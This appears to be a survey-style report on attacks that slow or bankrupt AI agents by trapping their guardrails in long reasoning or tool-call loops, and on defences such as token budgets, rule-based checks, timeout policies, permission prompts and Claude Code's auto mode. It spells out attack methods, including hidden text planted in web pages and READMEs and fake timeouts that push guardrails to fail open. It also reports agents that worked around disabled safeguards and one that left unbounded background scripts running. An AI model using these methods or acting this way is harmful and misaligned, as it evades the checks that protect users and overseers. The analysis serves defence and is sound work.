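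Some guardrails get stuck in a loop. Once a guardrail has written several headings in the new format, those headings lead it to write more of them. In looping cases, the model gave the headings 9.6 times as much attention weight as in normal cases, and its uncertainty about the next token was half as high. Both measurements are consistent with a model mechanically filling in a form, but they don't prove what starts the loop.

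To find text that would trap a guardrail in long reasoning, the researchers ran a guardrail called TS-Guard-8B on their own computers. A program altered candidate texts, measured how long the guardrail reasoned about each, and kept those that produced the longest reasoning for another round. An LLM suggested the changes in one version of the search, while a cheaper version worked without an LLM.

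### The 13- to 63-fold increase

The researchers tested the resulting texts on eight models acting as guardrails. They used cases from AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and AgentHarm, a benchmark in which users ask agents to do harmful things. The table gives the range across all three benchmarks and both versions of the search.

| Model | Increase in reasoning length | Longest average reasoning, in characters |
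|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40–63× | 80,803 |
| TS-Guard-8B | 40–50× | 47,736 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 13–34× | 56,117 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17–28× | 61,981 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19–26× | 521,697 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17–24× | 19,987 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15–24× | 38,644 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18–24× | 28,872 |

The paper describes this as a 13- to 63-fold increase in tokens, but the experiment counted characters of reasoning and compared them with the reasoning on harmless text of the same length. The two measures should be close. The paper also presents all eight models as evidence that the attack transfers, but the researchers developed the attack text on one of them, TS-Guard-8B. Transfer to the other seven is still strong evidence that an attacker doesn't need access to the target.

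A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean longer output. Qwen3.5-9B has a middling ratio but by far the longest output, because it writes about 20,000 characters even for an ordinary check. That is about as much as GPT-4o-mini wrote in its worst attack condition. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini are small models from 2024, so newer guardrails may behave differently.

### Delays in four kinds of agent

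The researchers then attacked complete agents. The table shows the results for the place where planted text caused the largest peak in each system.

| Kind of agent | Guardrail | Average increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team of agents | NeMo Guardrails | 8.0× delay | 148× delay |
| Web browsing | WebGuard | 27.6× delay | 131× delay |
| Coding | Risk rating built into OpenHands | 25.9× reasoning tokens | 36.3× reasoning tokens |
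| Desktop control | ShieldAgent | 14.4× delay | Not reported |

The 148-fold delay occurred in a single check, which took 731 seconds instead of about five. Most checks in that system were much less affected. The effect also depended on the subject, with token use rising 12.3-fold on average in healthcare tasks but only 1.3-fold in legal ones.

The web agent used a test shop whose pages contained text hidden from human visitors but present in the page structure that the guardrail read. In the worst case, a checkout, the guardrail took almost 22 minutes over 15 steps. Across ten shopping tasks, the guardrail's average token use rose from 793 to 31,203 per task, so the attack would also work as a denial of wallet.

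In this test, OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, had no separate guardrail, so the same LLM chose each action and rated its risk. The planted text was most effective in the README, the file that introduces a code repository, because agents tend to read it early and keep it in context. Text planted there can also affect every later session, including other developers' sessions. Planted text in the README or a configuration file slowed the agent and also made it rate legitimate actions as risky, which could get them blocked.

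The paper estimates that an attack through the README could raise the time spent on checks in one coding task from 138 seconds to over 59 minutes. That estimate seems to multiply the whole time per action by the increase in reasoning tokens, so it is probably too high. It is also unclear how many tasks the averages cover, because the paper describes 20 tasks but its results table lists only three for each location.

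The desktop result needs a larger correction. ShieldAgent runs three checks on every action, but its training makes it stop after about 170 tokens per check. The researchers got the 14.4-fold delay by forcing it to keep writing past that point, which an attacker who can only plant text can't do. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a guardrail trained to be brief resists the attack.

### One document that delays other agents

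A company may use one guardrail for many agents. If the guardrail handles requests one at a time, a slow check delays every request queued behind it, a problem known as head-of-line blocking. A document that traps the guardrail in long reasoning can therefore delay agents that never opened it.

In one experiment, four worker agents under a supervisor shared a guardrail. When one worker read a poisoned document, the others waited 113 to 146 seconds, and overall throughput fell by 23.3%. The paper links this to a check lasting over 12 minutes, but workers queued behind such a check should have waited longer, so the checks in these runs were probably shorter.

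Separate queues would protect the other workers in that arrangement, but they help less when several agents receive the same document. In another test, one agent collected material and passed it to three specialists, each with its own check, so one document caused three long checks. In a four-stage pipeline, the delays from the stages added up.

Agents in a team often rewrite material before passing it on. Rewriting can remove planted text, but it isn't a dependable defence. In one case, an agent reorganised material into tables, and the guardrail's reasoning grew from 135 to 20,425 characters.

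### What happens at the time limit

An operator can set a time limit for each check, but must then decide what happens if the guardrail hasn't reached a verdict by then. The shopping experiment tested both choices with a 30-second limit.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Average delay per step | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 s | 0 |
| Attack, no 30-second limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 s | 5 |
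| Attack, allow after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 22.3 s | 17 |
| Attack, block after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 57.5 s | 34 |

When the program failed closed, blocking actions whose checks timed out, it completed the denial of service. It blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the average delay was longer than with no time limit, perhaps because the agent kept trying. Failing open, which let those actions through, kept the agent working but removed the protection. In one run, the agent submitted a payment after ten of its checks had timed out. Overall, the agent completed one more task when the program failed open than it did without an attack, probably because the timeouts also let through actions that the guardrail would have blocked by mistake. With only ten tasks, though, a difference of one may be chance.

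In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found some form of failing open in 30 of 40 popular open-source agent systems, though not always in a safety check, and most cases weren't exploitable. For example, Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional policy check that allows the tool call if the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails. Two later safeguards would block the call if they received an error, but the check has already turned the error into an ordinary approval. A guardrail that ran out of tokens before giving its verdict could easily leave an unreadable reply.

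An agent may also work around a missing safeguard on its own. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) made protective services fail on purpose, and the agent worked around the missing safeguard in 41 of 249 runs.

According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code fails closed, denying an action if the server that reviews it returns no verdict, for instance because the check timed out. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it can stop the agent's turn. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, notifies the agent when a review times out and adds that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. This makes the cause easier to diagnose, but a retry that includes the same planted text may time out again.

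*From Shield to Target* concludes that the attacker wins whether the operator allows or blocks actions when the guardrail times out. That is true if one rule covers all actions, but an operator could allow a product search that is still unchecked after 30 seconds and block a payment. The attacker could then prevent purchases but not price comparisons, and the timeout would never let an unchecked payment through. Asking the user instead would let them allow or block the action, but would mean more approval requests.

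### Filters, token limits and stronger models

One of the three defences the researchers considered was a small classifier that looks for prompt injections before the guardrail reads the text. It gave the planted texts less than a 0.1% probability of being injections, compared with 100% for familiar attacks. The planted texts are fluent and resemble a safety analysis, so a filter strict enough to catch them might also remove real security documents.

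A token limit caps the computation used by each check, but it creates the same dilemma as a time limit. In the test with a team of agents, the guardrail used up its token allowance and then passed malicious content it would normally have blocked. A fixed limit can also cut short the check of a genuinely hard case, so *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of this kind of attack, favors limits that adapt to the difficulty of each case. Adaptive limits may work less well here, because the planted text is designed to make an easy case look hard.

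The third option was a more capable guardrail. The paper argues that stronger models produce longer loops because they follow the planted template more faithfully, but its evidence is mixed. In the web experiment, the attack multiplied delay by 27.6 for GPT-4o-mini but by only 6.9 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. A better model might also learn to recognise the trick, and the researchers suggest training guardrails to do so. Until that works, a larger model would mainly increase the cost of each wasted token.

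### Keeping the planted text away from the guardrail

The researchers didn't test a guardrail that never reads untrusted content. Claude Code's auto mode comes close to having one. The paper likens auto mode to OpenHands, where one LLM both acts and judges, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. An attacker would have to get the agent to copy the text into a tool call.

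This protection makes some judgements harder. If the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the number came from a search result or the agent made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for better resistance to injections.

Codex's reviewer does read relevant tool results, so it is more exposed in principle. It runs at a low reasoning setting, which should reduce the computation each check takes but may not prevent a loop. It also judges only actions that would leave the sandbox, the restricted area where Codex can work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports 720 such actions out of 10,000 in an illustrative sample from inside OpenAI. Fewer reviews mean fewer chances for planted text to cause a delay, though one very long review could still hold up a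 task.

Another approach is to limit what the guardrail can write. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a model that returns its decision as a single token, with a median time of 19 to 25 milliseconds per call. The model writes no reasoning, so planted text can't lengthen it. However, it is difficult to keep good judgement without written reasoning. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, compress the reasoning into ten internal steps that the model doesn't write out. Their guardrail averaged 84.5% accuracy and ran about 11 times faster than a comparable reasoning model.

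### The cost of rules and models

A rule-based check like the one in FIDES avoids the problem more simply. It compares labels and applies fixed conditions, so it does the same work whether an email contains a lunch invitation or an elaborate fake risk assessment.

Rules also add much less delay in ordinary use. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured the time that guardrails for robots and similar agents added to safe tasks. AgentSpec, which uses only rules, added 0.00 seconds per task. Guardrails that made one call to a specialised model for each check added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds. Those that used several LLM calls or longer reasoning added 7.59 to 22.81 seconds. Two of the slowest also use rules, but an LLM adapts the rules to each scene or reasons about each movement, so "rule-based" guardrails of this kind could still be vulnerable to long reasoning.

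The time per check also varies widely. In *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), a check that searches text for fixed patterns took about a quarter of a millisecond. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a reasoning guardrail that took 0.6 seconds and wrote 196 tokens per check, while TS-Guard took about 0.9 seconds. If TS-Guard's delay grew in proportion to its reasoning, a 45-fold increase in reasoning would lengthen each check to about 40 seconds. Some guardrails are slow even without an attack. TRIAD, the system in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), raised the average time per step from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds, partly because the agent sometimes had to revise its plan.

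Developers added LLM guardrails because fixed rules can't handle situations nobody anticipated. A rule can forbid payments to unknown accounts, but it is hard to write one that determines whether an unusual payment makes sense for the user's task.

According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of coding agents, the newer version of OpenHands adds fixed rules for dangerous commands to the LLM's risk rating. When several analysers disagree, it can take the most severe rating, and it treats a broken analyser as reporting high risk. This prevents a failed LLM check from cancelling a warning from the rules. However, an attacker who breaks one analyser can make a harmless action look dangerous, and if OpenHands is set to ask for confirmation of risky actions, the user would then have to approve it.

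Fast rules don't prevent other attacks on availability. An outsider's email can still block a report in FIDES, and a message can still persuade a planner to stop. Planted text could also make the quarantined LLM reason at length, since that model has to read untrusted text. Quick checks don't prevent repeated actions either, because a rule that permits a search will usually permit the same search fifty times.

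## Tool-call loops made of permitted steps

A policy check usually examines one proposed call at a time, so it misses a loop in which every read or retry is permitted. Even if each step is reasonable, the loop can leave the user with a long wait and a large bill. A limit on total time and spending would catch this, but it also has to let long, legitimate tasks finish.

### How the cost of a loop grows

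Loops are expensive because the model rereads the whole conversation at every call. Suppose the conversation starts at c tokens and each call adds r tokens, mostly from the tool's result. The model then reads c tokens at the first call, c + r at the second and c + (k − 1)r at call k. Over n calls, the total input is:

nc + rn(n − 1)/2

With c = 5,000 and r = 2,000, ten calls use 140,000 input tokens, fifty use 250,000 + 2,450,000 = 2.7 million, and a hundred use 10.4 million. Once the loop is long, doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the total. The largest single call in the fifty-call loop is 103,000 tokens, under 4% of the total, so a limit on the size of each call could easily fail to stop the loop.

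In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the same formula to explain denial of wallet. An attacker can increase the number of calls or the amount each one adds. A single large item is also enough, because the model rereads it at every later call. L extra tokens that arrive after call j add L(n − j) tokens to the total. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which lowers the bill but doesn't stop it from growing.

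### Three attacks on a customer-service agent

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests three such attacks on a benchmark that simulates customer service for airlines, shops and other businesses. The attacker can change what tools return, but not the agent or the program that runs it.

- In the growing-context attack, the attacker adds 128 KiB of repetitive text after a tool call, with instructions to keep complete records. This happens up to four times per task.
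- In the oversized-output attack, the attacker pads one tool result with 64 to 512 KiB of repeated text.
- In the false-timeout attack, the attacker intercepts up to four tool calls. The tool never runs, and the agent receives an error that tells it to try again.

The table shows results for the Qwen3.8-Flash model at the highest strength of each attack. For each task, the undefended agent had the same subtasks as the defended one, but no token budgets.

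| Attack | Tokens per task, undefended | Tokens per task, defended | Tasks completed, undefended / defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% / 76% |
| Growing context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% / 43% |
| Oversized output | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points lower with the defence |
| False timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% / 48% |

The oversized output multiplied the undefended agent's token use by five, although the attacker changed only one result. The growing-context attack planted as much text in total but had far less effect. Its four insertions each added about 24,000 tokens to the agent's use, which is close to the length of one insertion. The agent seems to have processed each insertion only about once, so the text may not have stayed in the conversation as intended. Tasks that failed early would also have lowered the average.

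The false timeouts reduced task completion more than they increased token use. The share of tasks the undefended agent completed fell from 76% to 43%, while its token use rose by 22%. Since the experiment allowed at most four errors per task, it doesn't show how long an agent would keep retrying a tool that never worked.

The fake errors also arrived immediately. A tool that stalled could use up time without using many tokens. Chen and colleagues limited each tool call to 120 seconds and each task to 35 minutes, so a tool that stalled every time would use up the 35 minutes during the eighteenth call, unless another safeguard stopped the task first.

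### How Bounded Autonomy limits spending

The defence gives control of spending to a trusted program called the host. A gateway inside the host handles every model and tool call. A task runs as follows:

1. The host loads a fixed plan of subtasks, each with its permitted tools and a test for whether it is complete. The agent can choose its steps within a subtask but can't add subtasks.
2. Each subtask gets one token budget, B = 1.02 × max(Y, q). Y is a high estimate of the tokens needed, based on earlier runs without attacks, and q is the most that the first model call could use. Retrying or restarting a subtask doesn't earn a new budget.
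3. Before each model call, the gateway reserves the most that the call could use. Afterwards it charges the actual amount and returns the rest to the budget.
4. When the agent finishes a subtask, the host checks the business records to confirm it. The next subtask receives a short summary of the facts instead of the whole conversation.
5. If the budget runs out, or the agent keeps repeating itself without progress, the host freezes the subtask. It can then rebuild a clean conversation from verified facts and try again. All such attempts share a recovery pool of 10% of the task's total token limit, and the host allows at most three.

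The summaries reduce token use even when nothing goes wrong, because results accumulate only within a subtask. If the fifty-call loop above were split into five subtasks of ten calls, each starting again at 5,000 tokens, the total would fall from 2.7 million tokens to 700,000.

The gateway guarantees that a task never exceeds its total token limit, provided the host is secure and the provider reports usage correctly. Chen and colleagues don't guarantee that the task will finish, and they describe recovery as best-effort.

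The defence worked best against oversized output, where it held the average between about 201,000 and 219,000 tokens whatever the size of the planted text. It saved only 5% against false timeouts. At full strength, the growing-context attack stopped more tasks with the defence than without it. Results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were similar, and there the defended agent also completed fewer tasks than the undefended one under the strongest timeout attack.

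The test set had 127 tasks, so a difference of three percentage points is about four tasks. Chen and colleagues also compared their defence with an agent that had no budget, so it is unclear how much better the defence is than a plain token limit. Somebody has to define the subtasks and completion tests in advance, so the design suits a company that handles the same kinds of request every day but would be hard to use for a general assistant.

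### Loops caused by tool servers

Many agents connect to other companies' tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A malicious tool can return text that keeps the agent calling tools. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A2M*, built an attack that first rewrites a tool's name and description until agents choose it often, then refines what the tool returns. On GLM-4.6, the model they used to develop the attack, it multiplied token costs by 32.4 (counting each output token as five input tokens). On four other models, without further tuning, it multiplied them by 2.7 on average. Agents still chose the malicious tools fairly often on those models, so the main difficulty was getting them to keep calling tools afterwards.

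Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier studies that measured increases of up to 142 and 658 times from loops through tool servers. They themselves study tool results that stay in the conversation after the tool has finished. In one example, a search tool returns partial matches with a note that more are on the next page. Requesting the next page is a sensible, permitted call, but the agent then has to read the first page again as well.

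The paper compares six versions of the attack. Some padded every result, some spread the loop over several tools, and others started with small results and made them larger later. In the 69 attack sessions whose price could be calculated, the average cost was $0.82 and the highest was $3.40. The most expensive of nine harmless sessions cost $0.025. The added cost could matter to a company that runs thousands of sessions a day, though it matters little to one user.

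They also report a session whose total input was 14,293 times that of its first call. The attack sessions opened with a request of 2 to 10 tokens, so this ratio probably reflects how small the first request was more than how large the total was.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the bluntest version of the attack always ended within two turns. The version that began with small, harmless-looking results kept the agent going longer, and its average ratio of total input to first-call input was 17 times higher.

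### Slowdowns that leave the answer correct

*OTora* needs only one extra permitted call. Planted text leads the agent to open a web page that the attacker controls. The page contains a hard reasoning problem and instructions to keep reasoning at length in later steps. Because the page stays in the conversation, those instructions can affect every step that follows. The table gives the results for a shopping agent after it had opened the page.

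| Model | Time without attack | Time under attack | Increase in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18 s | 170 s | 5.1× |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 30 s | 325 s | 9.7× |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 s | 310 s | 9.1× |

The agents still made the right purchase at least as often as before. However, the attacker first has to get the agent to the page. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, which the attacker could access only through its public interface, the best planted text did this in 58% of cases, and the page's contents then took effect in 82%. If the two rates are independent, the whole attack would work about 48% of the time. The corresponding figure is 87% for Llama, whose internals the attacker could inspect. All three models are old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring an irrelevant problem.

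### Overruns without an attacker

Agents also overspend by accident. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed overruns that users reported publicly between 2023 and 2026, across 21 agent projects. One user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Another spent $235 in four days because Claude Code got stuck in a loop while condensing its own conversation. Developers often fixed such faults within days, but Khan found no case where they fixed one before at least one user had paid for an overrun.

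The full catalogue has 110 entries, because it also includes requests for spending limits and developers' admissions that none existed. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries, though two people who independently sorted the entries agreed only moderately on the groups. The catalogue doesn't show how common overruns are, since Khan looked for projects where people had reported them.

None of these incidents was an attack, but they make attacks more plausible. A false timeout recreates a situation in which agents already overspend on their own, and the bill would look like it came from an ordinary bug.

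The opposite mistake happened in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that gave agents email accounts, a chat server and command-line access for two weeks. Two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and took one of them down. In fact, a person had been prompting them again every few messages, so the agent went offline because of a false alarm.

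The researchers then tried to create a loop on purpose by having someone who didn't own the agents tell both of them to answer each other's messages with a comment and another question. The first version of *Agents of Chaos* reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The later web version corrects the duration to about an hour, after which the agents themselves cancelled the scheduled jobs that kept the conversation going. The last call of the fifty-call loop alone would use more than 60,000 tokens.

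Another test had a more lasting effect. An agent asked to update a file and monitor it started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. Such simple scripts can run without calling the model, so a token budget wouldn't stop them. The operator would also need limits on running programs.

### Step limits, budgets and repeat detection

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of steps, which several agent toolkits allow, but steps vary greatly in cost. In the fifty-call loop, the last call reads about twenty times as much as the first. Khan tested step limits from three toolkits on a task with a spending cap of $0.0054, and spending reached as much as 1,395% of the cap, or about 7.5 cents. The cap was tiny, but the test shows that a step limit does not reliably keep spending under a cap.

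A step limit can also be too strict for ordinary work. In one test, Zhang and colleagues found that a limit of five consecutive tool-using turns interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows, each of which needed 8 to 12 steps. When they later applied the limit only if the conversation was also growing unusually fast, it interrupted none of the workflows.

A token or dollar budget measures the cost more directly, but if the program adds up spending only after each call, one expensive call can take the total over the limit. Khan's program, like the gateway in *Bounded Autonomy*, reserves the money before the call. Khan's program never exceeded the cap in live tests, but by default it reserves four to six times what a call actually costs, so it can refuse a call that the user could afford. With the $0.0054 cap and Claude Haiku 4.5, it avoided overspending by refusing to start.

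Two further problems make budgets harder to enforce:

- Some providers bill for hidden reasoning that the ordinary limit on output doesn't cover, so the program may reserve too little. Khan recommends using the provider's own reasoning limits for such models.
- Several agents may share one budget. If they all check the balance before any of them has paid, each can spend the same money. This happened in all 30 runs of Khan's test when the code didn't protect the balance, and in none when it did.

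Repeat detection is meant to recognise the loop itself. Identical calls are weak evidence of an attack because an agent working normally may check a job's status until it finishes, or repeat a request after a real timeout. An attacker can also avoid identical calls by changing the text or sending the agent from one tool to another.

Zhang and colleagues instead measured how quickly the conversation grew. Their detector stops the agent if, for example, the input grows by more than 10,000 tokens between calls. It raised two false alarms in 1,050 harmless runs and usually caught recorded attacks early. When they designed attacks to stay just below its threshold, the other limits stopped the attacks, but only after they had cost up to $0.105.

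The host in *Bounded Autonomy* also checks whether the business records have changed, which is harder to fake through a tool's output. This check works well for refunds and bookings, but a research task may need many searches before it changes anything outside the conversation, so the check could flag careful work as a loop.

### When the budget stops the task

An attacker may be able to exhaust an agent's token budget before the agent finishes its task. Suppose a task needs ten model calls, the last of which writes the answer. With c = 5,000 and r = 2,000 as before, the task uses 140,000 input tokens, and the operator sets a seemingly generous budget of 200,000. The attacker adds 10,000 tokens to the first tool result. The model reads them at each of the nine remaining calls, which raises the total to 230,000.

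After nine calls the agent has used 197,000 tokens, and the budget can't cover the tenth. The user pays for nearly the whole task and gets no answer. Without a budget, the user would have paid for another 33,000 tokens and received the result.

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Qwen with budgets but no recovery step completed 21% of tasks under the growing-context attack, 23% with oversized output and 31% with false timeouts, averaged over all attack strengths. Adding recovery raised these figures to 58%, 64% and 55%. Most of the defended agent's successes under attack therefore depended on recovery after the budget or another safeguard had stopped it.

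Recovery helps because it removes the planted text before continuing. If the agent got more tokens but kept the same conversation, it would spend tokens on that text again. But the recovery pool can run out too, and the attacker may be able to interfere with the new attempt. Under the timeout attack, 41% of the subtasks that entered recovery still failed.

A tight budget can stop legitimate tasks even without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues ran 24 ordinary workflows on Mistral Small 4 with a fixed limit of $0.10, and the agent completed 13. It completed 22 when the budget started at $0.10 and could rise to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the host verified progress. They didn't test a fixed limit of $0.16, so some or all of the improvement may come from the extra money. The progress test still improves security because an attacker who keeps the agent busy without completing milestones can't unlock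 the rest of the budget, though they may be able to use up the first $0.10 before the agent reaches a milestone.

It is often better to reduce the amount of planted text that stays in the agent's context. A limit on the size of each tool result would have cut most of the 10,000 extra tokens in the example, although it could also cut off a long document that the task needed. Another option is to shorten old results. In tasks that depended on earlier results, Zhang and colleagues found that the agent succeeded 2 times out of 12 on each of two providers when those results were deleted. It succeeded 10 and 11 times when ordinary code replaced them with short summaries of the facts.

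The program can also pause when the budget runs out and ask the user whether to extend it. This keeps the work done so far and lets the user judge whether the task is worth a larger budget, but an attacker who can keep exhausting the budget can also keep interrupting the user.

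## What Claude Code users do with permission prompts

Permission prompts protect users only if users read them. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code suggest that users approve nearly every request and that many turn the prompts off. Anthropic has responded by making auto mode the default, so that a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The classifier can block harmless actions, and after enough refusals Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

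### What a 97% approval rate means

In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier put the figure at 93%. Users approve only 61% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97 out of 100 were for harmless commands, such as running tests. The comparison with plans is also imperfect, because a user may reject a plan just to change a detail. To find out whether users read the prompts, researchers have to plant a request that users should refuse.

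Anthropic studied 1,053 professional testers, whom it paid through a research vendor, as they used Claude Code in a test environment rather than on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, since only the text of the prompt had changed.

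Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its block rate didn't change with session length. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110 commands.

The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but some of it could also come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly get through more prompts. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own machines, which may have made them less careful. A reviewer that refused everything would have caught every dangerous command, so the comparison with auto mode also needs a false-alarm rate. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same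 sessions.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

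### How users switch the prompts off

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Such a rule can be narrow, for instance allowing one test command. But 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for a whole interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything the shell can. (Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.)

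In addition, 62% had either used bypass mode, which skips nearly all checks, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Users have a good reason to set broad allow rules, because the agent waits at every prompt. One developer complained to researchers that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But a rule that allows every Python command still applies when the agent later reads an attacker's web page. Ordinary prompts have led many users to set such rules without any attacker involved, and an attacker who deliberately floods users with requests might get others to do so sooner.

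### What developers say about their own habits

The developer's complaint comes from *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), for which Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

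People tend to overstate how careful they are. Nearly half of this group said they read requests carefully, but fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. The two figures come from different people in different settings, so the gap between them is only rough evidence of overstatement.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

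Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference could be due to chance. Code review can't make up for approving actions without close review, because a command that deletes data or a file read that exposes a password may not show up in the code.

Developers who knew of the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

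Developers who inspected the changes an agent made to files were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without scrutiny. A list of changes gives them something concrete to check, which many prompts don't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The user's review of requests was a factor in 105 of them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31, with some overlap. In one of its examples, an ordinary command to build a program also runs a malicious component that reads the user's login key, and even an attentive user would see only the build command. Public reports can't show how common such failures are, since most sessions that go well are never written up.

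Approving requests is only one way to supervise an agent. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. Intervening this way may be a better use of attention than answering every prompt, but it requires someone to watch the agent.

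### When people write their own rules

Another remedy is to let people decide in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

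One group approved or refused each action. A second group saw only the ten actions an LLM referred to them, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | LLM refers some actions | Own rules |
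|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions that ran | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Time spent per person, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules let more unrequested actions through than either other group. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then usually approved the action when prompted. A person approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

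The approval rate for this group leaves out actions that a "never" rule had already blocked, so it may look worse than it should. But the group also let more actions through when all seven are counted. Only the difference from the first group remained significant after statistical correction. The experiment can't show why people approved more after writing rules. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported feeling in control.

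Even so, these participants were much more careful than Anthropic's testers. The group that had to approve or refuse every action refused about 60% of the unrequested ones. They answered only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of them. The testers had to spot one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to what a developer faces. Manual approval also blocked some legitimate work, since the same group refused about 6% of the actions the task required.

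### How auto mode decides

Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. Version 2.1.283 extended the default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Auto mode allows most file reads and edits inside the project without a check. It also applies the user's narrow rules but ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code. A classifier judges most other actions in two stages. In the first, it answers with a single token and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again and reasons in writing before deciding. Most actions pass at the first stage, so planted text has few chances to trigger the long reasoning that slowed other guardrails.

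Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's instructions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is rough because it represents about nine actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

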